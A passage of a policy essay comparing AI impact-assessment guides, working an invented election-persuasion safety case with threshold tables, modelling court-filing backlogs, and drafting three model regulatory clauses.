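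The Council of Europe suggests taking account of "high scope and long-lasting effects on persons, institutions and society in general" when considering democracy and the rule of law. Its areas of concern include electoral information, judicial independence, public consultations and automated news. It also asks whether a system could do wider harm when people use it alongside similar systems, which studies of single models tend to miss.

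However, the method is voluntary and sets no thresholds, and the Council lets assessors choose how to combine the four judgments. The Council also expects assessors to describe the system's purpose and setting. They can do this for a tool that screens benefit claims, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot would have to describe hundreds of settings or write something too general to be useful.

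The third guide, the *AI RMF Core* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also voluntary. Organisations that follow it record a system's possible good and bad effects on individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet. They estimate the likelihood and size of each effect from evidence such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports, and then make an initial decision on whether to proceed. Next, they measure the risks, starting with the most significant, and document any they cannot measure.

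Recording those gaps would help with institutional effects, which developers can easily leave out of a policy because nobody has measured them. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high or low. NIST also says development and deployment should stop when a risk is unacceptable, such as when severe harm is already occurring. But it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, and it allows a company's own experts to check the work if they did not build the system. NIST is now revising the framework.

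| Guide | Does it name courts or elections? | Who sets the pass mark? | Most useful part to borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Not in its introduction | The organisation, through its own thresholds | Template and approval process |
| HUDERIA | Yes, both, with examples | Public authorities or the project team | Question about the combined effect of similar systems |
| NIST framework | No, only "society" in general | The organisation, within the law | Record of risks that it could not measure |

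None of the three contains a pass mark, so a company could follow any of them carefully and still release a model that most electoral officials would consider harmful. A legislature that wanted a release condition would have to set its own pass mark.

### An election claim, worked through

Suppose a developer wants to release a new chatbot model six months before a national election. All the figures in this example are invented. The developer claims that offering the model through its own chatbot will not move more than an agreed share of voters from one side to the other before election day. *Safety cases for frontier AI* assumes that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, so the developer has to support this claim before release.

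The country has five million voters, and 20 per cent of them, or one million, discuss the election with the chatbot. The conversations produce a net shift of 2 points among these people, meaning that 20,000 more voters move towards one side than towards the other. By election day, 40 per cent of the shift remains, which leaves 8,000 voters. Half of those would have moved anyway after using an older model or a competitor's. The new model has therefore moved 4,000 voters, or 0.08 per cent of the electorate:

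0.20 × 2 points × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.08 points

Each of the four figures is a sub-claim that needs its own evidence.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 20% of voters discuss the election with the model | Records from the previous model and a public survey | Use may jump in the last week | A survey during the campaign finds 30% |
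| The net shift among them is no more than 2 points | A randomised experiment in which volunteers ask their own questions | Paid volunteers may behave differently from ordinary users | A larger experiment finds 3 points |
| No more than 40% of the shift lasts until the vote | A second survey a month after the conversations | Repeated conversations may add up | The second survey finds that 60% remains |
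| At least half would have happened without this model | The same experiment with older and rival models | Rivals may change or withdraw their models | Other models produce a shift of only half a point |

Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases that attach evidence to a claim without reasoning that connects the two. Here the multiplication is that reasoning, and a critic can challenge it as well as the figures. Multiplying the four figures assumes they are unrelated, but the people who use the chatbot most may also be the easiest to persuade, or the most likely to remember what it told them. In that case, the true effect would be larger than 0.08 points.

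A single experiment could test most of the argument. The developer could give the new model to a random half of its users, leave the rest with the old one, and survey both groups after the vote. The expected difference among users is 2 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 0.4 points. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes given earlier, detecting it would take about 250,000 people in each group. Only a company with a very popular chatbot could find that many, and many people would object to an experiment on voters during an election even if the users agreed to it.

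### How the threshold decides the verdict

Whether 0.08 points is acceptable depends on the threshold. A shift of 0.12 points would have roughly erased Biden's lead in Georgia in 2020, because each switched vote changes the margin by two. Georgia lets a losing candidate request a recount if the margin is half a point or less, and a shift of 0.25 points could reverse a result that close. An electoral authority might prefer a threshold of 0.05 points to leave room for the effects of other companies' models.

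| Assumptions | Shift, in points | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.12 | Threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.08 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 40% of voters exposed | 0.16 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Net shift of 1 point | 0.04 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The whole shift lasts, because people ask just before voting | 0.20 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Four fifths would have happened anyway | 0.03 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
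| All inputs low (10%, 1 point, 20% lasting, 20% due to this model) | 0.004 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| All inputs high (40%, 4 points, 60% lasting, 80% due to this model) | 0.77 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The highest estimate is almost 200 times the lowest, although no single input varies by more than a factor of four. Between those extremes, the same evidence can pass or fail depending on who sets the threshold. A developer could defend a threshold of 0.25 percentage points because few elections are closer than half a point. A small party might want a much lower one. In Germany's February 2025 election, BSW missed the 5 per cent it needed to enter parliament by less than 0.02 points.

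Thresholds for physical disasters are also disputed, but people at least agree on what to count. *Safety cases for frontier AI* illustrates its method by calling a risk unacceptable if there is at least a one-in-ten-million chance each year of an event that kills 1,000 people. For elections, people could disagree about what to count, such as lost votes or changes in the parties' shares. Suppose that one voter in ten asks the chatbot how to vote, that 1 per cent of the answers are wrong, and that one in five people given a wrong answer misses the vote because of it. In the country of five million voters, 1,000 people would lose their vote. If they supported the parties in the usual proportions, no party's share would change, and the model would meet every threshold in the table.

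A rule therefore needs a separate limit for wrong answers about voting. It should also set both limits before the study starts, because a developer that already knows its result is 0.08 can easily find reasons for a limit of 0.1.

### The same form applied to court filings

The form works less well for a slow effect such as the courts' growing reliance on machine-written filings. Suppose a developer claims that its new model will not lengthen the average wait for a hearing by more than 10 per cent. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the wait is proportional to 1/(*c* − *f*), where *c* is the number of filings a court can handle in a year and *f* is the number it receives.

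A hypothetical court can handle 10,400 filings and receives 10,000, so it has spare capacity for 400. If one developer's model adds 25 filings, the spare capacity falls to 375 and the wait grows by about 7 per cent, and the developer's claim holds. But if twelve developers each add 25, the spare capacity falls to 100 and the wait becomes four times as long. The twelfth developer alone lengthens it by 25 per cent, only because it came last. In a court that could handle 12,000 filings, the twelve models together would lengthen the wait by only 18 per cent.

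The developer cannot make this calculation for thousands of courts because it doesn't know their spare capacity. Each court can make it for itself, but it also responds to the change by hiring clerks or altering its rules, so even a good forecast may turn out wrong.

Judges and clerks who mostly read fluent machine-written arguments may also gradually get worse at noticing weak ones. A developer could claim that clerks will catch as many false citations and bad arguments five years from now as they do today. A court could test this each year by giving its clerks sample filings with planted errors. If they caught fewer each time, that would count against the claim, but it would not show whether any company's model was responsible, or which one.

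If an effect takes five years to appear, the model would probably be out of use before anyone could observe it. A claim about that model would also have lapsed. The example in *Safety cases for frontier AI* allows for a year of expected improvement in what people can do with the model, after which the developer has to write a new case. On that schedule, a claim about one model would last only about a year.

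The developer can honestly promise only to count requests for help with court documents and to tell the courts within a month if the number rises sharply. That would be useful, but it is a promise about procedure, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* says a safety case must be about outcomes. For effects like this one, a reporting duty would more accurately describe what the developer can do than a safety case would.

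### Three model clauses

The following clauses show how each of the three positions might look in a law or a company policy. The numbers are illustrative. The first makes a study a condition of release:

> A developer may not offer a covered model to more than one million people until the authority has accepted the developer's election study. The study must show that the model correctly answers at least 99.5 per cent of the authority's questions about voting, and that it will probably sway fewer than 0.12 per cent of voters. If the authority has not decided within 60 days, the developer may release the model.

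The study itself would be cheap by the industry's standards. To detect a shift of 2 points, the developer would need about 10,000 volunteers in each of two groups, who would cost $200,000 at $10 each. A delay of up to 60 days would cost the developer and its users far more. The authority would also need staff who could challenge the developer's figures. A developer could most easily evade the requirement by describing a new model as an update to one the authority has already accepted. The law could prevent this by covering any change that alters the test results by more than a set amount.

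The second clause suits a company that wants to keep its scaling policy narrow:

> Only the risks listed in this policy can delay a release. With each major release, the company will publish the other societal effects it considered, its reason for leaving each one out, and the evidence that would lead it to add that effect.

Part of this wording follows the August 2025 version of METR's template, in which the company publishes which risks it considered and why it included or excluded them. Complying would take the company a few days, and the public would suffer any serious harm left off the list. A company could evade the clause by giving the same stock reason every time, such as that an effect is not specific to its model. The clause also requires the company to name the evidence that would change its decision, which makes evasion harder because outsiders can look for that evidence, though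 nobody could force the company to act on what they found.

Such lists can also shrink without much notice. The August template gave freedom of expression, economic security and the concentration of power as examples of risks to review, but the same passage in the November version has no examples.

The third clause puts the study outside the company's safety documents:

> A company whose AI services have more than five million monthly users in the country must send the statistics office quarterly counts of conversations about voting, court proceedings and public benefits, using the office's definitions. The office will publish a yearly report that combines the data from all such services. Any court, ministry or agency that the office finds in the report to be under strain must publish a response within 90 days.

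This clause would not delay any release. It would cost public money unless the government charged the companies, as Massachusetts does with its casinos. Users would lose some privacy even if the companies sent only totals. A company could evade the clause by counting too narrowly. For example, a tenant who writes that the landlord has changed the locks may need help with a court case but not use the word "court", so software that searches for legal terms would miss the conversation. The office could check for this by sending each company sample conversations that the office's own staff had already classified. People who run a model on their own computers would not appear in the counts, so the office would also have to survey litigants about how they wrote their filings.
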